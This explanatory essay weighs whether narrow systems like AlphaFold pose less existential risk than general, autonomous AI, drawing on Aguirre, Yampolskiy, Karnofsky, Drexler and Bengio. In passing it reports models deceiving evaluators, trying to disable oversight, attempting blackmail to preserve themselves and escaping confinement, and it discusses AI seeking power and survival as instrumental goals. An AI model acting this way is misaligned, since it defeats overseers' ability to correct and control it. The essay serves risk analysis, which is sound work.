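# Narrow and General AI as a Dividing Line for Existential Risk, and the Commercial Pull Toward Generality

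## What narrow AI, general-purpose AI and existential risk mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in how many kinds of work they can do. A chess program only plays chess, while the models behind ChatGPT write essays, translate, explain tax rules and program computers. People who worry that AI could end human civilisation, or cripple it for good, disagree about whether the danger depends on this difference. Two claims recur in the argument. The first is that narrow systems carry little existential risk, while broad systems able to act across many domains carry most of it. The second is that developers build broad systems anyway because there is more money in them.

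Narrow AI here means a system that its developers train for one task or a small family of tasks, and must retrain before it can do anything else. General-purpose AI can perform a wide range of tasks, including some it wasn't specifically trained for. Both definitions follow *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay that argues against building AI that is highly autonomous, general and capable all at once. Aguirre also gives a test that is easier to apply than the definitions, which is whether people can predict the range of tasks a system can do. A strong chess program may play a move that no human foresaw, but people know it will only play chess. The range of tasks a general-purpose system can do is hard to predict.

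### AlphaFold, a narrow system

The usual example of a powerful narrow system is AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind built to predict the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional structure, and biologists want to know the structure because it helps explain what the protein does. Determining a single structure in the laboratory takes months to years. When *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) described the system, experimenters had determined the structures of about 100,000 unique proteins out of billions of known sequences.

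AlphaFold takes in the amino-acid sequence of one protein, along with the sequences of related proteins lined up against it. The related sequences help because two positions in the chain that tend to change together across many species are probably close to each other in the folded protein. The network holds this information in two arrays, one for the aligned sequences and one for every pair of positions in the chain. A stack of 48 processing blocks updates both arrays, using each to correct the other. Some of the updates work on triples of positions, since the three distances between any three points have to be geometrically consistent. A second stage then treats each amino acid as a free-floating rigid piece, starts all the pieces at the same point, and shifts and rotates them into place. The network runs its output through the whole process again several times. It produces a position for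 every atom heavier than hydrogen and a confidence score for each amino acid.

DeepMind trained the network mainly on structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimental results, by penalising the distance between predicted and true atom positions. It then used a trained network to predict structures for about 350,000 further sequences, kept the high-confidence predictions, and trained again from scratch on these and the archive structures. During training, DeepMind also hid parts of the aligned sequences and had the network fill them in, a technique also used to train language models.

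In a blind test in 2020, AlphaFold's median error along the protein backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper received the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work, as *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* notes.

AlphaFold does not explicitly predict zinc ions bound to a protein, though Jumper and colleagues found a case where it placed the atoms around one accurately. It also cannot explain in words what a protein is for, pick the next protein to study or order a chemical, so a person has to do these things.

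### A general-purpose model on the same points

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is no longer current, but it is the one for which a compute comparison exists, and its successors share its basic design. These models take in text, and often images, and return text or computer code. Developers first train them to predict the next fragment of text in a very large collection of writing, then adjust them using people's ratings of their answers.

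Language models are trained to predict the next fragment of text, and some people call them narrow because that sounds like a single task. Aguirre replies that this is misleading, because predicting text well takes many different abilities. To continue a proof, a recipe and a legal judgment, a model needs some knowledge of mathematics, cooking and law. This seems right, since AlphaFold and GPT-4 both learned by prediction but differ in the range of things they can do after training. The word "narrow" should therefore describe that range rather than the form of the training objective.

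The limits of a general-purpose model are much harder to state than AlphaFold's were. GPT-4 turned out to have abilities that its trainers neither intended nor predicted. Aguirre's March 2025 list of weaknesses includes made-up facts and trouble with long plans that need high accuracy, but developers have since replaced the models it describes, and any such list goes out of date quickly.

The two systems also differ in training compute, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Aguirre gives roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 and puts AlphaFold at one hundred-thousandth of that, or about 2 × 10²⁰. He shows no calculation for the ratio, but it is plausible. RoseTTAFold, another protein-folding model, needed at most 3.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, at a cost of around $10,000, according to *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools*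 (2023). Even if Aguirre's figure for AlphaFold were ten times too low, GPT-4 would still have used about 10,000 times as much compute. AlphaFold 2 also has only around 95 million adjustable numbers, or parameters, according to *SimpleFold* (2025), while the largest general models have up to trillions.

Narrow models can also take a lot of compute to train. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* describes xTrimoPGLM-100B, a model that researchers trained only on protein sequences. Its training used about 6 × 10²³ operations, roughly the scale of GPT-3, OpenAI's general language model of 2020.

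### Generality, agency and capability

An AI system can be "more advanced" in at least three ways, and much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating them as one. Generality is how many kinds of task a system can do or learn to do. Agency, or autonomy, is how far it plans and acts toward goals without step-by-step human direction. Capability is how well it performs the tasks within its range, however small that range is.

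*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) offers scales for autonomy and generality. The autonomy scale, adapted from the one for self-driving cars, runs from A.0 (the system acts only as a person dictates) to A.5 (it performs all tasks without oversight). The generality scale runs from G.0 (no ability in any domain) to G.5 (able to do every human cognitive task). The best-known capability scale comes from *Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), which compares systems with skilled adults. As Kasirzadeh and Gabriel summarise it, an "Emerging" system is about level with an unskilled person, a "Competent" one performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one at the 90th, a "Virtuoso" one at the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one better than everybody.

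| System | Generality | Agency | Capability at its own tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | One game (G.1) | Picks every move, inside a game that a person starts (A.3) | Beyond the best humans |
| AlphaFold 2 | One task and close relatives (G.1 to G.2) | Returns a structure when given a sequence (A.1) | Close to laboratory accuracy for most proteins |
| Self-driving car (Waymo) | Driving and navigation (G.2) | Drives unaided in most conditions (A.4) | Carries passengers without a driver, with occasional remote help |
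| Chatbot (ChatGPT-3.5) | Several unlike domains (G.3) | Answers when asked; a person checks and acts (A.2) | Broad but inconsistent |
| Coding agent | Several unlike domains (G.3) | Writes, runs and corrects code over many steps (A.3 or higher) | Expert on many programming tasks |

Of these five systems, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated only Waymo and ChatGPT-3.5. The chess engine's grades are inferred from their ratings of the Go program AlphaGo, and the coding agent's from their ratings of the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with access to software tools. AlphaFold's grades are inferred from the definitions alone. The capability column is not based on a common test, so it supports only rough comparisons.

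Even so, a system can rank high on one scale and low on another. A Waymo car acts far more independently than a chatbot but can do far fewer kinds of tasks. AlphaFold is better than nearly everything else at predicting protein structures but has almost no agency.

The table also gives a chess engine the same autonomy grade as a language model with tools, because the engine makes every decision within its game. People don't fear chess engines, so autonomy in this sense cannot be what worries them about AI. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also grade the complexity of the goals a system can pursue and its efficacy, which is how much it can change and where (inside a simulation, in the outside world through people who act on its output, or in the physical world directly). AlphaGo scores E.1 on efficacy, Claude with tools E.3 and Waymo E.4. Writers on AI risk usually use "agency" to mean some mixture of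 these properties, and the word has no settled meaning. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) drew its list of the attributes of "agentic" AI from 21 separate works.

Agency is also the easiest of the three to change after training. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) does not class ChatGPT on its own as agentic, but it does class as agentic a system that takes a research question, searches for papers, filters them and writes up the findings. Both could use the same language model, with the second adding software that lets the model search, act on what it finds and continue. A developer can therefore turn a chatbot into an agent without making the underlying model any broader, which makes it harder to judge a model's risk just once, on release.

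A system that leaves decisions to people is often called tool AI. It may be narrow, like AlphaFold, or fairly broad, like a chatbot that only advises.

### How general is general?

*Levels of AGI* classifies systems as narrow or general and rates both kinds on the same performance scale. AlphaGo is a narrow system at the Virtuoso level. ChatGPT is a general system at the Emerging level, and in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's account, no general system had reached a higher level as of around 2024. The classification is useful because it separates skill from breadth, so a narrow system can rank above a general one in performance. The top level for general systems is one way to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), though definitions vary a good deal. Aguirre's "full" AGI can do essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, and can learn new skills and apply them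 in new domains.

There may be no clean break between narrow and general AI, although the two columns suggest one. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat generality as a matter of degree, with steps between a system that has mastered one game and a system that can handle most human cognitive work. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in their book *AI Snake Oil*, according to Understanding AI's *Six principles for thinking about AI risk*. They reject the division into general and not general, and describe generality as a ladder that computing has been climbing from the start. The earliest machines did one job each, such as tabulating a census. Programmable computers could do a new job with new software instead of a new machine. Machine learning removed much of the software writing, since a developer could collect data and train a model on it instead. Language models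 removed even the data collection for many purposes, because the user can describe the task in English. Writing in 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor thought that AI was not very high on the ladder yet, though they did not claim to know how many rungs were left.

AlphaFold has become slightly more general over time. DeepMind designed it to predict the structure of single proteins, but Epoch AI describes how researchers later adapted it to predict how several protein chains fit together (AlphaFold-Multimer) and whether changing one amino acid in a human protein is likely to disrupt that protein (AlphaMissense). Protein language models are more general than AlphaFold because they learn from huge numbers of unlabelled protein sequences and aren't built for one task. Researchers then fine-tune the same model, training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data, to predict structure, function or interactions.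 These models are useful for many tasks, but only within biology. Like AlphaFold, they are biological AI tools, meaning models trained on biological data to predict or design things like proteins and DNA. In Epoch AI's data, the largest protein language models used about ten times as much training compute as the largest specialised protein models.

If the ladder picture is right, as the protein models suggest it mostly is, then the claim that narrow systems are safe and general ones are dangerous is incomplete. Either risk grows gradually with breadth, or something changes at a particular rung, and anyone who believes the latter needs to say which rung and why. Lawmakers who try to define general-purpose AI face the same difficulty.

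### Existential risk and three routes to it

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The second part covers futures in which people survive but can never recover what they lost, for instance under a tyranny that nobody can remove. A pandemic that killed a hundred million people would be among the worst events in history, but it would not meet the definition if civilisation rebuilt afterwards. A case for existential risk from AI therefore needs evidence that a system can do serious harm, and also reasons to think that the harm would not stop or that people could not recover from it.

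One route is misuse, in which a person deliberately uses AI to cause harm. The system needs no agency of its own, since the human supplies the goal. Aguirre points out that anyone who wants a chemical weapon today must fund a team of chemists and persuade them to do something obviously illegal. A capable and obedient AI system could remove both obstacles. According to Understanding AI, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people can already make dangerous viruses in laboratories, and that securing the labs and regulating the materials is a better defence. The two sides disagree about where to put the safeguards as much as about the size of the threat.

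Loss of control differs in that nobody has to intend the harm. A system acts against its operators' intentions, and they can no longer stop or correct it. Aguirre's version involves AI that improves itself until it is far more capable than the people meant to oversee it. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI acting alone would ever be more capable than people working with AI of their own. The disagreement depends on how quickly one system could pull ahead of all the others, and on whether the others would in fact help people. This route requires some degree of agency, because a system that only answers when asked does little that anyone would need to stop.

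In the remaining route, harms accumulate gradually, without a single decisive event. Companies hand one kind of work after another to AI systems, a few firms come to run much of the economy, and people lose the skills and institutions they would need to take decisions back. At some point the loss becomes permanent. Aguirre describes a similar concentration of power and thinks it could happen even if every system did what its owner wanted. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect highly specialised agents to cause trouble mostly within their own domains, while general-purpose agents may spread risks from one part of society to another. That is some reason to link gradual accumulation with breadth, but a large enough collection of narrow systems, each taking over one sort of human judgement, might have the same effect.

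## The case that danger begins where generality, autonomy and high capability meet

Aguirre makes the fullest case for building narrow systems and holding back from certain general ones. He is a physics professor affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks. He thinks the worst danger starts when a single system is highly general, highly autonomous and highly capable, and he doesn't object to generality by itself. To make the point, he expands AGI as "autonomous general intelligence". OpenAI's definition of AGI also includes high autonomy. When Aguirre wrote, in March 2025, he thought only humans combined all three properties.

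### What people can predict about a system

The argument starts from what people can know about a system before they use it. Aguirre distinguishes its scope (the domains in which it works), its behaviour (the kinds of things it does there) and its results (its specific outputs). A narrow system, like the chess program, can surprise people only in its results, while a general-purpose one can surprise them in all three.

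Aguirre traces this to the way language models learn. They pick up whatever skills help them predict text, and no engineer chooses which ones. He also mentions two other sources of unpredictability. Often the only way to find out what an algorithm will do is to run it, and AI systems can give different outputs for the same input because they include some randomness. But people also have to run a chess engine to learn its next move, and that doesn't worry them, so his case rests on the abilities that nobody planned.

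An unplanned ability may be harmless, as when a chatbot turns out to write good limericks. To pose a real danger, a system has to be very good at something that matters and able to act on it without a person's help, which is why Aguirre adds capability and autonomy to generality.

### Any two of the three

Aguirre treats systems with two of these properties as risky but manageable. A personal assistant that is general and autonomous but not very capable will make mistakes, but people can notice them and stop it. A self-driving car acts on its own and may drive very well, but it can't do anything else. A highly capable general system that only answers questions leaves every action to a person. In each case, people keep some advantage over the system. Aguirre still expects managing such systems to take "major efforts". He compares AI tools to a chainsaw, which is dangerous in a way people can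 handle, and contrasts this with a pet tiger, which is dangerous by nature.

Aguirre grades real systems on intelligence, generality and autonomy, so their risk tier doesn't depend on breadth alone. A system counts as strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best. It counts as strong in generality if it has a wide scope, performs tasks it wasn't trained for and can learn new ones. It counts as strong in autonomy if it can carry out complex, multi-step tasks in the real world without much oversight, or if a developer could easily make it do so. By these tests, AlphaFold is strong in intelligence and weak in generality, and GPT-4 is the reverse. Neither has much autonomy, so both fall in the same risk tier, and Aguirre would let developers train either without asking permission. MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play several board and video games, is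 strong in both generality and intelligence, so it falls in a higher risk tier.

GPT-4's low grade for autonomy was partly a matter of design, but Aguirre thinks chatbots stayed tool-like mainly because they weren't competent enough for people to trust them with complex actions. In his example, a system that gets each step right 97% of the time will complete a 20-step task only about 54% of the time (0.97²⁰), while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will complete it about 98% of the time. A small gain in reliability can therefore produce a large gain in autonomy. If people are safe from a general system only because it makes mistakes, they can expect to lose that protection as developers improve it.

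### Why the full combination would be hard to control

An AI system that is general, autonomous and highly capable could do a person's whole job, while a system without all three properties could only help with parts of it. Aguirre thinks people would then lose control, either by handing it over or because the system takes it.

People can hand over control without anyone misbehaving. He imagines a chief executive whose competitors all use AI advisers that work many times faster than people. She gets one too, and its advice keeps turning out well. She can't follow how it reaches its conclusions, and checking them all would sacrifice the speed that made it worth having. In time, all she does is click "yes, go ahead". The adviser's breadth matters a good deal here, because a program that only forecasts demand would take over only one of her decisions.

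The version in which a system takes control requires more assumptions. Aguirre holds that any capable planner will find some intermediate goals useful, whatever its final goal is. Money, influence and staying switched on would help a system make a profit or reduce pollution. Companies already behave this way. A firm that only wants profit may seek political power to weaken regulation, or undermine research that shows its products do harm. He also argues that nobody knows how to make an AI system care about what people want. Developers reward a model for what it says and does, so it could learn to behave well without caring, much as a psychopath can know the rules of decent conduct and follow them when it suits him. Aguirre adds that evaluators had already caught models deceiving them and trying to disable oversight.

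He then has to show that people couldn't correct such a system once it was far more capable than they were. He asks the reader to picture a chief executive whose staff works at a hundred times her speed, and then, for a larger gap, a fern in charge of General Motors. He supports these analogies with Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from the study of control systems. As he roughly states it, a controller needs as many knobs and dials as the thing it controls has ways to vary.

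Stated that way, the law would imply that a thermostat can't control a room's temperature. A thermostat has one dial, yet it keeps a room with trillions upon trillions of air molecules at a steady temperature, because it only has to control the one quantity people care about. The law would be evidence against human control only if a superintelligent system could disrupt the things people care about in more ways than people could counter. That may well be true, but it is what Aguirre set out to show. He admits that the formal results in this area are less thorough than proofs in pure mathematics.

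Aguirre doesn't extend the argument to every general, autonomous system. He accepts that one at roughly the level of a human expert might be manageable, because the world already more or less copes with many clever people who have their own plans. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who has worked on AI safety for more than a decade, explained how people keep each other in check in an interview with the podcast The Great Simplification (2026). Nobody has found a way to make a safe human being, he said, and employees still steal data. But people are roughly equal in power, so a group can restrain any one member. Both men think the danger depends on a wide gap in capability between AI and humans as well as on the AI's generality. Aguirre expects the gap to open soon after AI reaches human level, because competing developers would keep improving their systems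 and the systems could help design their successors.

### What a narrow system lacks

To take control of anything, a system would have to know that it has operators who can switch it off. It would also need a goal that outlasts its current task, the ability to plan many steps ahead, and some means of achieving that goal, such as persuading people or breaking into computers. Aguirre's list of the abilities that a general autonomous agent draws on partly overlaps with these requirements. It includes a working model of the world, planning, self-direction and an understanding of the agent's own situation.

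AlphaFold has none of these. Its training data contained nothing about people, computers or AlphaFold itself, and DeepMind trained it only to predict proteins correctly, so nothing in its training would have led it to learn about anything else. Even if DeepMind made its predictions a thousand times more accurate, it would still have no information about its users. This seems the best reason to think that narrow systems differ in kind from general ones. When developers make a general system more skilled, it usually gets better at many things at once, which may include the skills a takeover would require, whereas AlphaFold can get better at predicting proteins without acquiring any of those skills.

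The argument depends on what the narrow task is. A program that only finds and exploits flaws in software is narrow, but its one skill is a means of taking control. The same is true of a system trained only to persuade, or a military system trained to keep operating under attack. Developers could also connect many narrow programs into a system that can plan, persuade and break into computers, even though no single program can do all three. Narrowness protects most against loss of control when the task has nothing to do with people, computers or conflict, such as predicting the shape of a protein.

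In *Stop Deploying General-Purpose AI Models For Everything*, an extract from his New York Times essay, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues against the way companies deploy chatbots. He writes that the industry can't guarantee that generative AI will follow its safety instructions, and he cites studies in which such systems deceived their operators or tried blackmail when something threatened their survival. He says AlphaFold and Waymo's driving systems won't misbehave in that way because their operating parameters are much narrower.

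This is nearly self-evident for AlphaFold, since a list of atomic coordinates can't contain a threat. Waymo's cars move through cities without a driver, and a bad enough error could kill someone, so Marcus must mean that narrow systems do a different kind of harm, not that they do none. A car's software may brake too late, but it has no channel for blackmailing an engineer. Engineers can also find, count and fix late braking.

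Marcus and Aguirre disagree about the source of the danger, though. Marcus told an audience in December 2025 that nobody can really align large language models, meaning make them reliably do what people want. But he also held that AGI could deliver the revolution that these models had failed to bring, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025). He objects to one way of building general systems, while Aguirre's objection would apply to a superhuman, autonomous general system of any design, unless its builders could prove that it was safe.

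### Testing against a specification

Safety engineers have their own reason to prefer narrow systems. They commonly approve a product by specifying what it should do and testing whether it does, especially in unusual conditions. Yampolskiy argues that this works for narrow software but breaks down for general AI. In his example, a tester can check that a flight-scheduling program never books a departure after the date on which the traveller has to arrive, and can list the other mistakes that matter, because the task defines what counts as a mistake. Nobody could write such a list for a system that does original physics, because the tester doesn't know what it will discover and so can't check beforehand whether the discovery will be harmful.

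Yampolskiy adds that testing itself becomes dangerous, because a capable enough system might escape during the test, before engineers have decided whether to release it. "Boxing" an AI system means confining it to a sealed-off environment, as researchers do when they study computer viruses. Yampolskiy thinks this only delays escape, because anyone who reads the system's output gives it a chance to influence them. He told The Great Simplification that he had published this prediction in 2012, and that the Hugging Face incident of summer 2026, in which OpenAI's agents worked together to get out of their confinement, bore it out. The incident shows only that confinement can fail in practice, whereas he predicted that every form of it must fail.

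The testing argument also has a gap. The check on the flight program only examines the booking, so it would work equally well for a general-purpose model that could do nothing except suggest bookings. And some narrow tasks allow too many mistakes to list. Driving is one, because city streets produce more odd situations than testers could anticipate. Testing seems to require a bounded job in a reasonably bounded setting, and developers can sometimes create both for a general model by restricting what it can see and do. Yampolskiy could reply that a clever enough model would get around the restrictions, but that reply is about the model's capability, and a weak general model might be perfectly testable in the same setting.

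He wants a permanent ban on superintelligence. He compares controlling it to building a perpetual-motion machine, since the controls would have to work forever without a single failure. He explains that his well-known figure of more than 99% for the chance of human extinction expresses this claim of impossibility, so it should not be read as an estimate built up from evidence. The figure deserves as much confidence as his proofs do, and he acknowledged in an interview with Info-Tech that one of them might contain a mistake. Requiring controls that never fail is also much stricter than what people require of aircraft or power stations, and it makes sense only if a single failure would be irreversible.

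### What tool AI would deliver

Aguirre and Yampolskiy both want developers to build tools instead, but they mean different kinds of tools. Yampolskiy would have companies stop training on all the data they can find and train an advanced model to solve only one problem, such as protein folding. A person would then use the model, which could be superhuman at that task.

Aguirre's category of tool AI is much wider. It includes narrow systems, general systems at about human level, and very capable "oracles" that answer questions but take no action. It also includes composite systems, in which several AI models and ordinary programs work together in ways that people can monitor. No single part would be close to AGI, though the whole might be both highly general and highly capable. Aguirre's programme therefore allows a good deal of generality, rather than returning to narrow AI, and puts the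 strictest conditions on autonomy.

When a tool does act by itself, Aguirre asks for a guarantee, meaning a probability of failure and a reason to believe that figure. Ideally the reason would be a mathematical proof, for instance that a person can always shut the program down. Today engineers can prove simple properties of short programs. He hopes AI will help them do the same for much larger programs and perhaps for AI systems themselves. He calls this "very ambitious", but his plan depends heavily on it.

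Aguirre claims that people would lose "surprisingly little" if AI development stopped at tools. Systems much narrower than ChatGPT already do some of the most impressive things in AI, including recognising speech, generating images and making scientific predictions. The machine-learning researcher Yann LeCun (2026) notes that the models that work well for proteins are specialised, though he also reports a hope that more generic models will one day make a wider range of predictions. Aguirre adds that the world already has nuclear physicists and medical researchers, who need better tools more than they need replacements.

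He also quotes the economist Michael Webb, formerly of DeepMind, who thought that if nobody ever trained a language model bigger than GPT-4, the existing ones could still power 20 or 30 years of remarkable economic growth. This is evidence for limiting the size of general models, but not for the idea that narrow models would have been enough.

The claim is most convincing for problems like protein folding, where researchers had a large archive of correct answers and a clear measure of error. Aguirre says developers can probably build a superhuman narrow system for nearly any discrete, well-defined task. But much valuable work is neither discrete nor well defined, such as choosing which disease mechanism to study next, where no archive of correct answers exists. Under his plan, people would keep doing this work at human speed, with better tools.

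He accepts that cures would therefore arrive later, and calls this a real drawback. But he argues that if AGI offers something that tools can't, humanity can still have it once somebody knows how to build AGI safely, whereas a fatal mistake would be final. He writes that almost everyone would still share in the rewards. The exceptions are the people who would die during the wait from something AGI might have cured, and there could be a great many of them if the wait were long.

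Tools also carry risks, and Aguirre discusses several, including help with chemical weapons, large-scale impersonation, lost jobs and personalised manipulation. He says "a clear…maybe" to whether people can manage them. He is hopeful only if tools stay about as powerful as the best systems of early 2025. Developers have since gone well past that level, so his reassurance doesn't cover today's strongest models. He would use liability rules and limits on computing power to steer companies towards tools. Yampolskiy told Info-Tech that he sees only a very small likelihood of the world settling for tools.

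### Where the line gives way

Some of Aguirre's footnotes complicate his picture. In one, he concedes that if developers push very hard on any one of the three properties, they tend to raise the others. He worries most that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily turn into an agent. His forecasts support this concern. He gave a 90% chance that developers would bring AI up to human level in agency by combining existing models with known techniques, and only a 5% chance that they would need new ones.

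Aguirre wants to treat "passive" systems more leniently, but he defines a passive system as one that would remain very limited in its ability to act even after modest modification. Hardly any leading language model would qualify, since a developer can turn a chatbot into an agent just by adding software. Aguirre suggests training models to be poor at planning, or building oracles that avoid questions about what to do. Either would make the product less useful, and a competitor might not adopt the same limits.

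Narrowness therefore looks like the hardest of the three protections to remove. A developer can make a passive chatbot autonomous with that extra software, and can make a weak general agent more capable by training a bigger model, which the industry does anyway. But to turn AlphaFold into a general system, DeepMind would have to start again with different data. This partly explains why people who worry about loss of control often use AlphaFold as their example, even when, like Aguirre, they don't think generality is dangerous by itself.

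Developers may also have to make a narrow system broader to get the last few points of performance on a task that takes place among people. Aguirre notes that driving is nominally a narrow task, and that fairly small AI systems can do it fairly reliably. But to be reliable enough for road safety, a system needs extensive knowledge of the world. For instance, it has to allow for a child who may run out after a ball, which no rule of the road covers.

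Aguirre proposes a hybrid in which a developer spends half of a computing budget on general training and the other half on a small range of tasks. The resulting system would be superhuman in its speciality and have near-human general intelligence. Because it would be both narrow and broad, a regulator would have to ask what it could do outside its speciality before deciding how to treat it.

His remaining concession, about misuse, is that an expert virology system should probably face stricter oversight than his tiers would otherwise give it, "even if narrow and passive". Such a system, like AlphaFold, is strong only in intelligence, so counting properties would group the two together. But the virology system may be far more dangerous, because a person who wanted to start a pandemic would supply the goal, the planning and the physical work. AlphaFold's lack of information about its operators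 is a good reason to believe that it will never resist them, but it doesn't show that they mean well, and a line between narrow and broad systems can't protect against operators who intend harm.

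## The case that agency matters more than breadth

Aguirre treats autonomy as one of three properties that become dangerous together. Other writers think autonomy, or the closely related property of pursuing goals, matters most. On their view, an AI system with knowledge of almost everything could still pose little risk of loss of control if it pursued no goals. Developers could then build broad systems without goals, though this would do little to prevent misuse.

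### Tools and agents

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a version of this in 2012 while criticising the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that worked on making advanced AI safe. A reader reposted the passage for discussion as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. His example is Google Maps, which scores possible routes on things like distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can take that route, ignore it or change the settings. The program plans routes far better than Karnofsky does, but it has no reason to trick him into taking one.

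Karnofsky defined tools and agents as systems that first calculate which action A would maximise some quantity P, given a set of data D. An agent then executes A, while a tool displays A, its likely consequences and some other actions that score well. *Tools versus agents*, a post about this distinction, imagines an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and comes up with two plans. One is to kill everybody, and the other is to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. An agent would carry out whichever plan scored higher. A tool would print both, and the person reading them would presumably reject the first.

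Karnofsky thought programmers could usually keep the two steps apart, because they already did so in most software. IBM's Watson gave its own answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could have listed its top candidates with a score for each. He expected general AI to work this way too. If a tool needed more data, it could report what to collect and why. Developers could use a tool to improve AI, in a process that stopped after a set number of rounds and produced another tool. Some people might still build an agent to get ahead of their rivals, but he thought they would ignore safety theory anyway, so stopping them would require security measures.

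Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, had argued earlier that even a question-answering system needs goals to decide how to think. He reasoned that the system must direct its own search to find a superintelligent answer among an enormous number of possible ones. Karnofsky found this vague and pointed out that ordinary software also searches without becoming an agent.

In his 2012 reply, Yudkowsky focused on how the tool explains its results. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move, but the full reason for the move was a tree of billions of move sequences. If a tool recommended a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody could confirm the claim by reading the sequence. The designers would have to score explanations as well as plans, and the obvious ways of scoring them go wrong. If the score depends on whether the user acts on the explanation and things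 turn out well, a useful falsehood may score higher than the truth. If it depends on whether the user ends up with accurate beliefs, a prediction that comes true only because the user believed it gets a perfect score. Either way, the program is selecting words for their effect on a person, which Karnofsky's tool was not supposed to do.

Yudkowsky thought tools might turn out to be the best design, but that building one safely would take much the same expertise as building a safe agent. His argument is strongest where people can't check the tool's advice. A driver soon finds out that a route is bad, but a government that follows a tool's economic plan may not know for years whether it was a good one. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* notes a related problem, that a system can make the world easier to predict by simplifying or controlling it. A forecaster rewarded for accuracy could therefore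 do better by influencing events than by understanding them.

Karnofsky separates the two steps, but if the instruction to execute is a separate piece of code, anyone can add it. Commenters under *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* made this point, and one added that Karnofsky had said so himself. They also expected people to add it, since agents are faster and can do more.

### Services with an end point

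In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argues that advanced AI needn't take the form of one powerful mind. He describes a large collection of services, each of which does a particular task with limited resources and time. The collection could do anything people hope to get from AGI without any single service needing to do everything, because it would include the service of developing new services.

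Drexler's main example is translation, which separates breadth of task from breadth of knowledge. The task is very narrow, since text goes in and text comes out, but a good translator has to know about sport, chemistry, philosophy and what motivates people. Drexler thinks a superintelligent translator would do the job best. Google had already trained a single network of 278 million parameters to handle 12 language pairs. Its internal codes for sentences with the same meaning clustered together whatever the language, so it had learned something like meaning, even though all it did was translate.

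Drexler's argument depends mainly on limiting the resources a system may use and how long it may use them. Aguirre and many others hold that money, influence and survival are useful for almost any goal. Drexler accepts this only for goals that reach into the indefinite future. Google's translator finishes its task when it has translated a sentence, and protection from being switched off next week would not improve the translation. Without these limits, even a subject as narrow as chess would not make a system safe. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking, around 1990, that the goal of playing the best possible game of chess could be served by turning all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery.

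Drexler also thinks that improving a system for a bounded task makes it safer, provided its developers count the computing it uses and its side effects against it. Designers leave out of a racing car anything that doesn't help it go fast, so it can't carry a busload of passengers. Similarly, he argues, a well-optimised AI component would have no spare computation for planning world domination.

He argues that nobody needs a single broad agent. Customers want particular things, such as a self-driving car or a proof of a theorem, and none of these takes every skill. They also want new services, but developing those consists of bounded jobs too, such as working out what the customer wants, proposing designs, testing a system and upgrading it. As AI took over more of these jobs, AI technology could improve faster and faster without any system rewriting itself. An agent that did all of this internally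 would need the same abilities, and people would find it harder to test its parts separately or compare rival proposals.

This seems right as a claim about what is possible, but it has done less well as a forecast. Drexler expected weak incentives to build broad agents, yet *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the leading AI companies as increasingly focused on building them. His point about racing cars also doesn't fit today's language models well, because a company that sells one model for translation, coding and legal research has no reason to remove any of those skills. The idea of the end point still holds, since a chatbot that translates a letter and stops is providing a bounded service, however much else it could do.

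### A model that explains and predicts

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning at the Université de Montréal, wants to remove goals from the model itself, so that safety doesn't depend on how people divide up the work. He and his co-authors call the result Scientist AI. He launched the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to develop it.

Bengio and colleagues break agency into three parts. Affordances are the actions open to a system, and a person with locked-in syndrome has none, however intelligent. Intelligence covers knowledge and the ability to reason with it. Goal-directedness means favouring one outcome over another when nothing in the evidence requires it. A chess program is goal-directed because it favours winning. A classifier that learns only to give accurate probabilities has no goal, but it gains one if its developer makes it give one category twice as much weight as another. By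 this standard, a language model that has only learned to predict human text also has no goals, though developers typically add goals in later training.

The Scientist AI proposal is based on the claim that loss of control requires intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness together, so removing any one of them would prevent most versions of it. Scientist AI leaves out goal-directedness and keeps affordances to a minimum, while its intelligence can grow without limit.

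It has two components. A world model takes in observations and produces theories about what caused them, each with a probability. An inference machine then takes a question X and a possible answer Y, and returns the probability that Y is correct. In the ideal case it averages over all the theories T that might explain the data D:

P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(T | D) × P(Y | X, T)

Suppose the data give one theory of how a drug works a probability of 0.9 and a rival theory 0.1. The drug would damage a patient's liver with probability 0.01 if the first theory is true and 0.5 if the rival is. The inference machine should estimate the risk as 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059, or about 6%. A system that adopted the likelier theory would estimate 1%, and a doctor who relied on it would underestimate the danger nearly sixfold.

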